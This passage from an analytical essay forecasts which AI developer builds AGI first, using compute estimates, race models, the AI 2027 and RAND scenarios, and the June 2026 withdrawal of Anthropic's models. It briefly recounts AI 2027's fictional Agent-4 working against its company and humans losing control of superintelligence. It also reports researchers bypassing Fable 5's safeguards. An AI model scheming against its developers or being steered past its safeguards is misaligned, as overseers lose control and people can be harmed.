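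The cup covers four months, and all the questions in the spring edition of the Metaculus tournament that Wilson analysed resolved within about five months. Both periods are much shorter than the time to AGI on almost any forecast. Most of the ForecastBench questions that have resolved so far are also short-term, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but people, not AI systems, made those forecasts.

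Some of the measured skill may also come from information that forecasters don't have for AGI. Entrants can see the current market price on ForecastBench's market questions, and Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the 527 entrants had demonstrably beaten that price. A system can therefore do well by staying close to a good price, but the only prices for who will build AGI first come from small crowds with weak incentives.

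AI systems make long-range forecasts much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated a 7% chance in five minutes for $8, and Preseen's estimated 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests that the systems reason much as a good human forecaster does, but all three could be wrong in the same way.

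Forecasters have often made the same errors about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous open questions in mathematics) that year, but AI has since solved one.

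Forecasters who underestimate the speed of progress may still be right about which developer is ahead, but their error about the date affects their forecast of the winner. If the true chance of AGI before November 2030 were 70% instead of 50%, the current leader's chance of winning in the two-period example would rise from 35% to 41%.

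## FutureSearch's forecast for 2026: ranking developers by compute, data and talent

Forecasters can also start from the resources each developer has. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, FutureSearch ranked five developers on five factors to forecast which would have the best AI systems at the end of 2026. Google had the best average rank, but the author picked Anthropic. In early December, that pick looks narrowly right on the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index but wrong on Arena.

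### Five factors

The forecast dates from around the start of the year, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were new. A rank of 1 is best.

| Developer | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
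| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

FutureSearch thought Opus 4.5 was probably the best model but considered the top three developers effectively tied on model quality. It ranked Google first on data because Google has Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs. It ranked Anthropic last on data and took Anthropic's strong models as evidence that data matters less than people think.

Google also came first on compute (computing power), because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. xAI came second because it planned to expand its Colossus data centre in Memphis to more than a million chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips from other companies, and the author thought they could at best avoid falling further behind.

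The talent ranks are based on impressions rather than staff numbers. The author thought Anthropic had the best people, the strongest sense of mission and the fewest departures. OpenAI had lost many researchers, and Google had excellent ones who might lack motivation. On automation, Anthropic's staff were already more productive because of its coding agent, Claude Code, while anecdotes suggested that Google's engineers barely used such tools.

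FutureSearch picked Anthropic because the author expected the winner to be whichever developer best used AI to speed up its own research. If talent and automation each count w times as much as each of the other factors, the weighted ranks add up to:

- Google: 4 + 6w
- Anthropic: 11 + 2w
- OpenAI: 10 + 4w

The lowest total wins. With equal weights (w = 1), Google beats Anthropic, 10 to 13. They tie at 14.5 when w is 1.75, and Anthropic leads at any higher weight. The author gave no weights but put Google and OpenAI "perhaps" joint second, which matches the result when w is 3. At that weight, talent and automation account for two thirds of the total.

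The talent and automation columns contain identical ranks, so the average effectively counts one judgement twice. If they were merged into one column, that column would need more than 3.5 times the weight of each of the other factors for Anthropic to rank first.

### What an average of ranks throws away

Ranks don't show how large the gaps between developers are. If the top three each get a 2 for model quality, since the author considered them tied, Google's average stays at 2.0, OpenAI's improves to 2.6 and Anthropic's worsens to 2.8. Anthropic then drops from second to third, so its second place depended on a difference that the author considered negligible.

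The average also depends on which other developers are in the table. Without Meta and xAI, which had the two worst averages, Anthropic's fifth places in data and compute become third places. The averages are then 1.8 for Anthropic, 2.0 for Google and 2.2 for OpenAI, so Anthropic ranks first with equal weights, even though nothing about these three developers has changed.

Averaging also assumes that strength in one factor can make up for weakness in any other, which is doubtful because even excellent researchers can't train a leading model without enough chips. And model quality is partly a result of the other four factors, so a developer that has already turned its talent into a good model gets credit for that talent twice.

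### Who uses the most chips

FutureSearch's compute column looks quite different from the later estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which cover the computing power each developer was using in December 2025. These estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | FutureSearch's compute rank | Epoch AI's estimate | 90% range |
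|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 3 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 2 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between owning chips and using them. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, more than any other company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about 69% of these, or 3.4 million, were running. Half of the running chips served Google's cloud business, including outside customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. That is 46% of all running chips, or roughly 1.6 million.

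The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic start from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic's figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, so it may be biased. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, which suggests a larger gap, although Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year.

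If Epoch AI's order replaces FutureSearch's compute column, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all average 2.2. Any extra weight on talent and automation then puts Anthropic first. Epoch AI ranks OpenAI first in compute and Google DeepMind second, but if the errors in its estimates are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more. If Google DeepMind had more, the averages become 2.0 for Google, 2.2 for Anthropic and 2.4 for OpenAI.

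### How compute changed in 2026

The prediction that OpenAI and Anthropic could at best avoid falling further behind has done badly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that both were adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown especially fast, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI planned to spend an average of about $12.5 billion a quarter in 2026, or $50 billion for the year, so Anthropic's third-quarter spending was about 80% of OpenAI's planned quarterly average.

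Some of Anthropic's new capacity came from xAI's parent company, SpaceX. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 SpaceX chips from October. FutureSearch had called xAI's expansion "the story to watch". The expansion happened, but SpaceX agreed to rent much of the capacity to two of xAI's rivals.

Google's supply has grown quickly too. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to about two million H100s in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than DeepMind's estimated total use nine months earlier. DeepMind will not get all of them, because Broadcom is also shipping TPUs for Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

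Spending shares are only a rough guide to shares of computing power. DeepMind mostly uses TPUs that Google owns, so it doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's cost per unit of compute may be less than half of OpenAI's. Anthropic may be paying unusually high prices for Colossus.

### Turning resources into probabilities

FutureSearch named a likely winner but gave no probabilities. A simple race model can supply them. Suppose each developer has a constant chance of reaching AGI in any given week, however long it has already been trying. If four developers have weekly chances of 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%, someone succeeds in about 1% of weeks, and in 40% of those cases it is the developer with the 0.4% chance. In general, if r is a developer's rate of success, then

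chance of being first = r / (sum of all developers' rates)

The forecaster still has to decide how the rate depends on resources. If twice as much compute lets a developer test twice as many independent ideas, the rate should rise in proportion to compute. It should rise more slowly if the extra experiments mostly repeat earlier ones, and faster if some ideas work only at a very large scale. The table shows four developers with compute in the ratio 4:3:2:1.

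| How the rate rises with compute | A (4) | B (3) | C (2) | D (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the square root | 33% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| In proportion | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| With the square | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |

Applying the same three rules to Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 gives:

| How the rate rises with compute | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
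| With the square root | 24% | 23% | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| In proportion | 28% | 26% | 19% | 16% | 10% |
| With the square | 36% | 30% | 17% | 12% | 5% |

Under the proportional rule, Meta and xAI have a combined 26% chance of being first. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave only 19% to all developers outside the top three, including the Chinese developers that this model leaves out. They evidently expected Meta and xAI to get less out of their chips than the leaders do.

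The model's most serious omission is existing leads. In the model, a developer one experiment away from AGI has the same chance as one that started yesterday with the same number of chips. Suppose AGI requires five more advances, and two developers split the total compute 60:40. Each time one of them makes an advance, there is a 40% chance that it is the smaller developer. If neither has made any of the five, the smaller developer has a 27% chance of completing them first. This is below 40% because luck tends to even out over several advances. If the smaller developer has already made two and its rival none, its chance rises to 58%, so the two-advance lead more than makes up for having a third less compute.

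The date of AGI doesn't affect the winner in this model either, because the rates never change. Actual rates change as developers buy more chips, copy each other's methods and possibly use AI to speed up their own research. Total compute is also an imperfect measure of effort, since it includes the chips that serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between customers and research in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. The gap in research compute was therefore probably smaller than the gap in total compute.

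In a later forecast for newer developers, FutureSearch avoided some of these problems by estimating when each would reach the frontier. It gave Safe Superintelligence, which has about 50 people and has raised roughly $8 billion, a median date of April 2031, with some chance of success as early as November 2027. FutureSearch based this on capital, compute and the number of senior staff hired from the leading developers. With a distribution like this for every contender, and earlier dates for those already close, a forecaster could draw a random date from each, record who came first, and repeat this thousands of times.

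### Do resources predict who leads?

One way to test FutureSearch's columns is to compare each column's ranking of the five developers with their order in late 2026, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are exactly reversed. For five developers, it equals 1 − S/20, where S is the sum of the squared differences between each developer's two ranks.

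In late October, the order on the Artificial Analysis index was Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. By mid-November, the top three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table assumes that Meta and xAI were still fourth and fifth.

| Ranking | Match with late October | Match with mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Data | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Compute, FutureSearch | 0.0 | −0.7 |
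| Compute, Epoch AI | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Talent and automation | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Average of FutureSearch's five columns | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The simple average matched October's order exactly, and the talent and automation ranks matched November's. Only a few points separated the top three on both dates, so the test can't show which weighting was better. It is evidence against the data column and FutureSearch's compute column. Epoch AI's compute order did much better, but Epoch AI published it in September 2026, after FutureSearch made its forecast.

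The author's knowledge of the models may also have helped with the talent ranks. Someone who already thinks Anthropic has the best model will probably think well of its researchers too. The author ranked Anthropic first on model quality, so a forecaster who assumed nothing would change would have made the same pick.

Some independent evidence supports the author's view of Anthropic. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 167 on Epoch AI's index of software engineering, against 164 for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra led the general index. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee in May at about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, but revenue per employee depends on demand as well as talent. OpenAI may be catching up on automation. In October, its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month.

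Meta is the clearest case of a developer with plenty of resources and poor results. Epoch AI's uncertain estimates put it at about 248,000 H100-equivalents for frontier AI at the end of 2024, compared with 209,000 for Anthropic. Meta also had far more data. Yet its next major model, Llama 4, disappointed in April 2025, and Meta released no other frontier model for a year. During that year it recruited leading researchers with enormous pay packages and spent $15 billion on a deal to hire Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI.

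Meta's next model, Muse Spark, ranked behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). In July Meta was still nine points behind the leader. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported that Meta's best available model trailed by five points, and that a version in limited preview was behind only Anthropic's models. In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder, trained in a gigawatt-scale data centre. Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that Meta's own tests showed the model matching or beating its rivals' latest models. But late that month Meta's best score was again nine points below the leader's, on a revised version of the index.

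Meta's record is more consistent with a delay of about a year between spending the money and getting close to the frontier than with resources quickly producing a leading model. Anthropic's record shows that a developer can lead with fewer resources, since it took the lead in 2026 with far less data than Google and, at the end of 2025, probably less compute (about a 79% chance on Epoch AI's estimates).

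*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimated how performance varied with training compute, release date and developer across 809 models released from 2022 to 2025. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. Across all the models, company-specific effects, such as better data or engineering, explained 14–18% of the differences. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance.

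This strong effect of compute is compatible with Anthropic's lead. Training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period of the study, which could easily explain why 2025 models were better than 2022 models. But OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as much total compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and a modest advantage in efficiency could cancel that out. Compute is therefore a much better guide to which developers can compete at all than to which of them will win.

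## AI 2027 and RAND's AGI futures: forecasting with scenarios

Ranking developers by their resources assumes that the race will keep its present form. That could change, for example if AI systems take over most research or a government takes control of the leading company. Scenarios are a way to think through such changes. AI 2027, the best-known AGI scenario, was published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company month by month until, in December 2027, the company builds superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In July 2025 the research organisation RAND publicised eight alternative futures. AI 2027 doesn't predict which real developer will win, and RAND's futures are mainly about countries, but both make assumptions about leads and government action that any forecast of the winner also needs.

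### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* by starting with the months up to mid-2025 and working out what would probably happen in each following period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started over. They drew on trends in computing power and benchmark scores, comments from over 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out how companies and governments might respond to one another.

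The AI 2027 team wrote the first ending, "race", without aiming for a particular outcome. They then wanted a more hopeful ending as well, so they wrote "slowdown", which starts from roughly the same situation and leaves people in control. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team had found no good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a similar scenario in 2021. He got many things wrong, but he predicted American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

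The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but the team kept the story's original timeline.

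### OpenBrain and its rivals

AI 2027 uses a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and assumes that its rivals are three to nine months behind. Its fictional Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that release dates can hide part of a lead. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a month after OpenAI's comparable o1, but OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months.

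We can't use the tabletop exercises to judge whether the race will have a single leader, because the authors usually assumed one. In a comment on the authors' AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo said their exercises normally had one leading company and a handful of close followers. He expected large data centres to matter so much that small developers would find it very hard to compete.

OpenBrain's lead grows because it gets more chips and its AI systems speed up its research. The table combines the story with projections from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the story's research supplements. A research speed of 10 means that OpenBrain makes ten months of ordinary progress on algorithms in one month.

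| Model | Training period | OpenBrain's share of world compute | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 6% | – |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 9% | 1.5 in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 14% | 3 in January 2027 |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 16% | 4 in March, 10 in June |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 18% | 50 in September |

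Better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from adding chips, which continues at its usual speed. Making algorithm research 10 times as fast therefore makes overall progress about (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5, times as fast.

Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would be the leader and projected that it would use 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Google's AGI work would use 16%, xAI and China's AGI projects 12% each, Anthropic 11% and Meta 6%. If each contender's chance of being first were proportional to its compute, OpenAI's would be 20/77, or 26%. OpenBrain's dominance in the story therefore depends much more on its head start and faster research than on having the most chips.

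In AI 2027, theft temporarily helps the follower. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. But by then OpenBrain is doing research at 25 times the ordinary speed and DeepCent at 10 times, partly because DeepCent has half as much compute. OpenBrain's recent speeds were between 10 and 25 times the ordinary one, so a two-month lead is worth 20 to 50 months of ordinary research on algorithms. DeepCent's six-month lag in mid-2026 was worth about nine. DeepCent is therefore falling further behind, though a forecaster who measured the lag only in calendar time would conclude that it was catching up.

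OpenBrain's American rivals also trail it, releasing models in July 2027 that approach the coding system it had in January. They ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but the White House instead draws up a plan to seize their data centres and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens to catch up. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%.

The two endings split in October 2027, after researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. They want to stop using it, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and has superintelligence by December, but people lose control of it. OpenBrain would literally win the race, because it would be the first to pass a test of AGI, but it wouldn't benefit much from winning.

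### Grading the story

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Giving equal weight to each prediction, rather than to each category, produced a mean of 75%. By July, newer data had also raised their main estimate to about 75%.

At 65% of the story's pace, the 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027 would become 32. The period in which AI goes from automating all coding to reaching superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. These calculations leave out both the slower growth in computing power that the authors expected and any extra speed from automated research.

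The business predictions have held up better. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario. OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026 in the scenario, and Anthropic took in almost half that in the third quarter alone. Dean expected the leading company to use around ten gigawatts of power by December 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

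*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, gives each prediction in AI 2027 a status such as "ahead", "behind" or "not yet testable" and publishes the evidence for and against it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of tasks that AI can complete in real research. The length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted.

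These assessments concern the pace of progress, not the lead over rivals. On the ECI, Fable 5.2's five-point margin in November equalled a lead of about four months, within the assumed three to nine. OpenAI roughly tied with it eight days later. By Raschka's measure, the best open Chinese model was about three months behind the public frontier in December, half of DeepCent's lag in mid-2026 in AI 2027. So far, the public race has been closer than the one in the scenario, although developers may have larger leads in private.

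### How the authors' dates moved

The AI 2027 forecasts shifted to later dates in 2025 and then to earlier dates in 2026. They use three milestones. A superhuman coder does any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. An automated coder is good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

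| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Both | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later in 2025 largely because of a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took Kokotajlo's later dates as confirmation that the original forecast had never been based on sound analysis.

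By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cited faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported small changes in August.

The large change in November followed a report by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes one of the main pieces of evidence, a chart of test scores for every model Anthropic has built, including three unreleased models better than anything on sale. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the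 speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the story. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. Their simple extrapolations now put a superhuman AI researcher somewhere between July 2027 and mid-2028. They all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance at somewhat under 50%.

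As with Metaculus' date forecasts, an earlier date favours today's leaders. METR's report could also be evidence about which leader will win, depending on whether OpenAI and Google are speeding up as much as Anthropic. Naam's figures suggest slower growth at OpenAI, but Anthropic has not published comparable ones. Anthropic's lead should grow if the difference is real, but it may only reflect two ways of measuring, in which case it would not be evidence about who will win.

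### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, sets out eight futures instead of one. An important difference between them is how centralised AGI development is, meaning whether a few projects control it or many developers and countries can build AGI. The futures also differ in which countries gain power and whether development continues at all. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), the newsletter announcing the report, highlights three of the eight.

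| Future | Development | Who ends up ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The New '90s | Centralised | The United States, with others trailing |
| Cold War 2 | Decentralised | American rivals gain, especially China |
| The Corked Bottle | Halted after a large-scale AI malfunction | Nobody |

Centralisation matters because it limits how many competitors can use a breakthrough. The United States can gain more than anyone else if a few American projects hold the most capable systems and keep them secure, but being first gives it a smaller advantage if many countries can build or copy AGI. Today's race is between these two cases. Only three developers have led the ECI, all of them American, but Chinese companies give away models that are a few months behind.

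In a forecast, "none of these" has to cover the Corked Bottle, among other outcomes. The New '90s and Cold War 2 give little help in choosing between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could each be the leading American project in The New '90s, so a forecaster certain of that future would still have to choose among them.

Readers can check AI 2027 against events because it gives numbers and dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues later calculated that events were running at 65% of the predicted pace. RAND's futures contradict one another, so at most one can come true in full, and nobody can grade them in the same way. They are meant to widen the range of outcomes that a reader considers.

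Anthropic, itself an AI developer, published two scenarios about competition between the United States and China in 2028, in which the outcome depends on government policy. It argued that if the United States and its allies stopped Chinese developers from evading chip controls and from training on American models' outputs, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, several times the current gap. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, so a forecaster should probably give its estimate less weight than an outsider's.

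### Scenario planning at Shell

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios about nuclear war in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell later turned the technique into a standard business tool. In the early 1970s, Shell planners led by Pierre Wack presented managers with several futures, including one in which oil-exporting countries forced prices up sharply. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. Shell is often credited with adapting faster than its competitors, though one success is weak evidence that the method works in general.

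Planners now use many versions of the technique. A simple one has four steps:

1. List the drivers, which are the forces that could change the outcome, and separate those whose effects are already fairly certain.
2. Choose the two or three uncertain drivers that would change the outcome most.
3. Write a consistent story for each combination of what those drivers might do.
4. For each story, name early signs that would appear if it were coming true.

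Who leads the AGI race depends partly on computing power, money, talent, theft, automated research and government action. Computing power in 2027 is among the easier of these to predict, because large data centres take a long time to build and many are already under construction. Two of the hardest things to predict are whether automated research will compound a lead and whether states will intervene. Combining the yes and no answers to these two questions gives four scenarios.

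| Does research compound the lead? | Do states intervene? | Who is likely to end up ahead | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The developer that leads when AI takes over most research | The gap between first and second grows over several launches |
| Yes | Yes | The developer a government backs, or a rival if a government stops the leader | Officials join a developer's management or give it rivals' chips |
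| No | No | Whichever close rival launches at the right time | Rivals match each new model within weeks |
| No | Yes | A developer with enough chips and permission to use them | New licences or export controls change the ranking |

In the first story, today's small differences matter a great deal. If AI doubles Anthropic's research speed but raises OpenAI's by only 50%, Anthropic gets a better model sooner, and that model may widen the gap further. Whether the gap keeps widening depends on how quickly research gets harder and how easily OpenAI can copy Anthropic's results.

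In the second story, politics matters as much as technology. *AI 2027* turns to this story in October 2027, when the White House puts representatives on a committee that oversees OpenBrain. A government could also merge several companies, so that no current developer wins under its own name. RAND's New '90s scenario could develop this way, although private companies could also keep development centralised without government help.

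The third story is closest to what has happened so far, so in that case a forecaster can rely fairly heavily on past ECI scores. The winner might be the company whose next large model happens to be ready when AGI becomes feasible, even if a rival led for most of the previous year.

In the fourth story, a state can change who leads by restricting chips or releases, but only for as long as the restriction lasts. Anthropic's two scenarios are mostly about this kind of intervention. If strict rules applied only to American companies, a Chinese developer a few months behind could take the lead without doing anything new.

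The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. METR's report is evidence for a compounding lead, while OpenAI's quick reply to Fable 5.2 is evidence against one. In June, a government showed it was willing to act by forcing the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

A forecaster can work out in advance how far each sign should change a probability. Suppose someone gives a compounding lead a 50% chance and thinks that a gap widening over three launches is three times as likely if the lead is compounding as if it isn't. Such a gap would then raise the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Choosing the factor of three before the launches makes it harder to interpret whatever happens as support for a favourite story.

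### Why a detailed story is improbable

If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. *AI 2027* contains far more than ten steps, including a successful theft, a new kind of AI memory and a leaked memo, and its authors gave some of them much less than an 80% chance. For this reason, Marcus called the exact story conceivable but put its probability at "very small".

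Prices on individual claims lead to the same conclusion. On Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, traders at one point gave a 70% chance to the revenue prediction and 62% to a change in how the public talks about AI. They gave 48% to AI being able to do everything a computer science degree teaches, 28% to a public model trained with a stated amount of computation by the end of 2025, and 9% to China nationalising its AI research. If the five predictions were independent, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 0.5%.

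But the steps are not independent, since faster AI progress would make most of them more likely. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of ten steps has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is (0.95¹⁰ + 0.65¹⁰)/2, or 31%. That is almost three times the figure for independent steps, though still much lower than 80%.

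Yet people often find a story more likely when it has more detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a suspension after an invasion would also count as a suspension for the first group. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

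A well-told scenario is especially likely to have this effect. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, and *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that its thriller plot about China overwhelms the argument about safety. Alexander replies in effect, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, that many readers missed the research supplements, which he thinks make the story a serious contribution to the debate. The supplements support some of the individual steps, but they can't make the whole sequence likely.

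### What scenarios can still tell a forecaster

A scenario's outcome can be likely even when its exact events are not. If an AGI leader could keep its lead in a hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.5% chance, it would have a 50% chance of keeping it. Rejecting the exact events of *AI 2027* therefore leaves open whether one developer will pull away. A critic who doubts that one will has to challenge an assumption that most of the hundred scenarios share, such as that a leader's AI will speed up research more than its rivals' AI will.

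Writing the story out makes such assumptions easier to find. A forecaster can give the leader a 60% chance without having thought about theft. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to decide when China would steal a model, how much the theft would help and whether it could happen again. They could easily be wrong about all three, but readers can see their assumptions and substitute their own. The team also invited readers to write different continuations from where they thought the story first went wrong.

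Scenarios also help people prepare, which was one of Kokotajlo's hopes in the introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the story, officials have very little time to decide whether to accept a possibly dangerous AI or give up a two-month lead. A government that considered the choice in advance could negotiate with its rival while the lead was longer, or decide what evidence would justify a pause. Those preparations could be worthwhile even if the scenario had a 5% chance of happening, much as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

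To forecast the winner, however, the forecaster has to supply the missing probabilities. Broad branches work better than complete plots because a few of them can cover every possibility. The four stories can serve as these branches if the forecaster classifies each possible future by what has happened when the first AGI arrives, and adds a fifth branch for futures in which AGI never arrives. The forecaster can then use the five probabilities as weights in a combined forecast.

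## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models: when a leader is stopped

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which took first place on the ECI. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for selected partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By a standard statistical method, this one case implies about a 30% chance of another forced withdrawal within a year. But the chance that a 19-day absence covers any given date is only about 2%, so the risk barely matters to a contract that settles on one day, although a withdrawal could still decide which developer builds AGI first.

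### How the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find weaknesses in software. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government sent the order after trying and failing to get Anthropic to pause the release.

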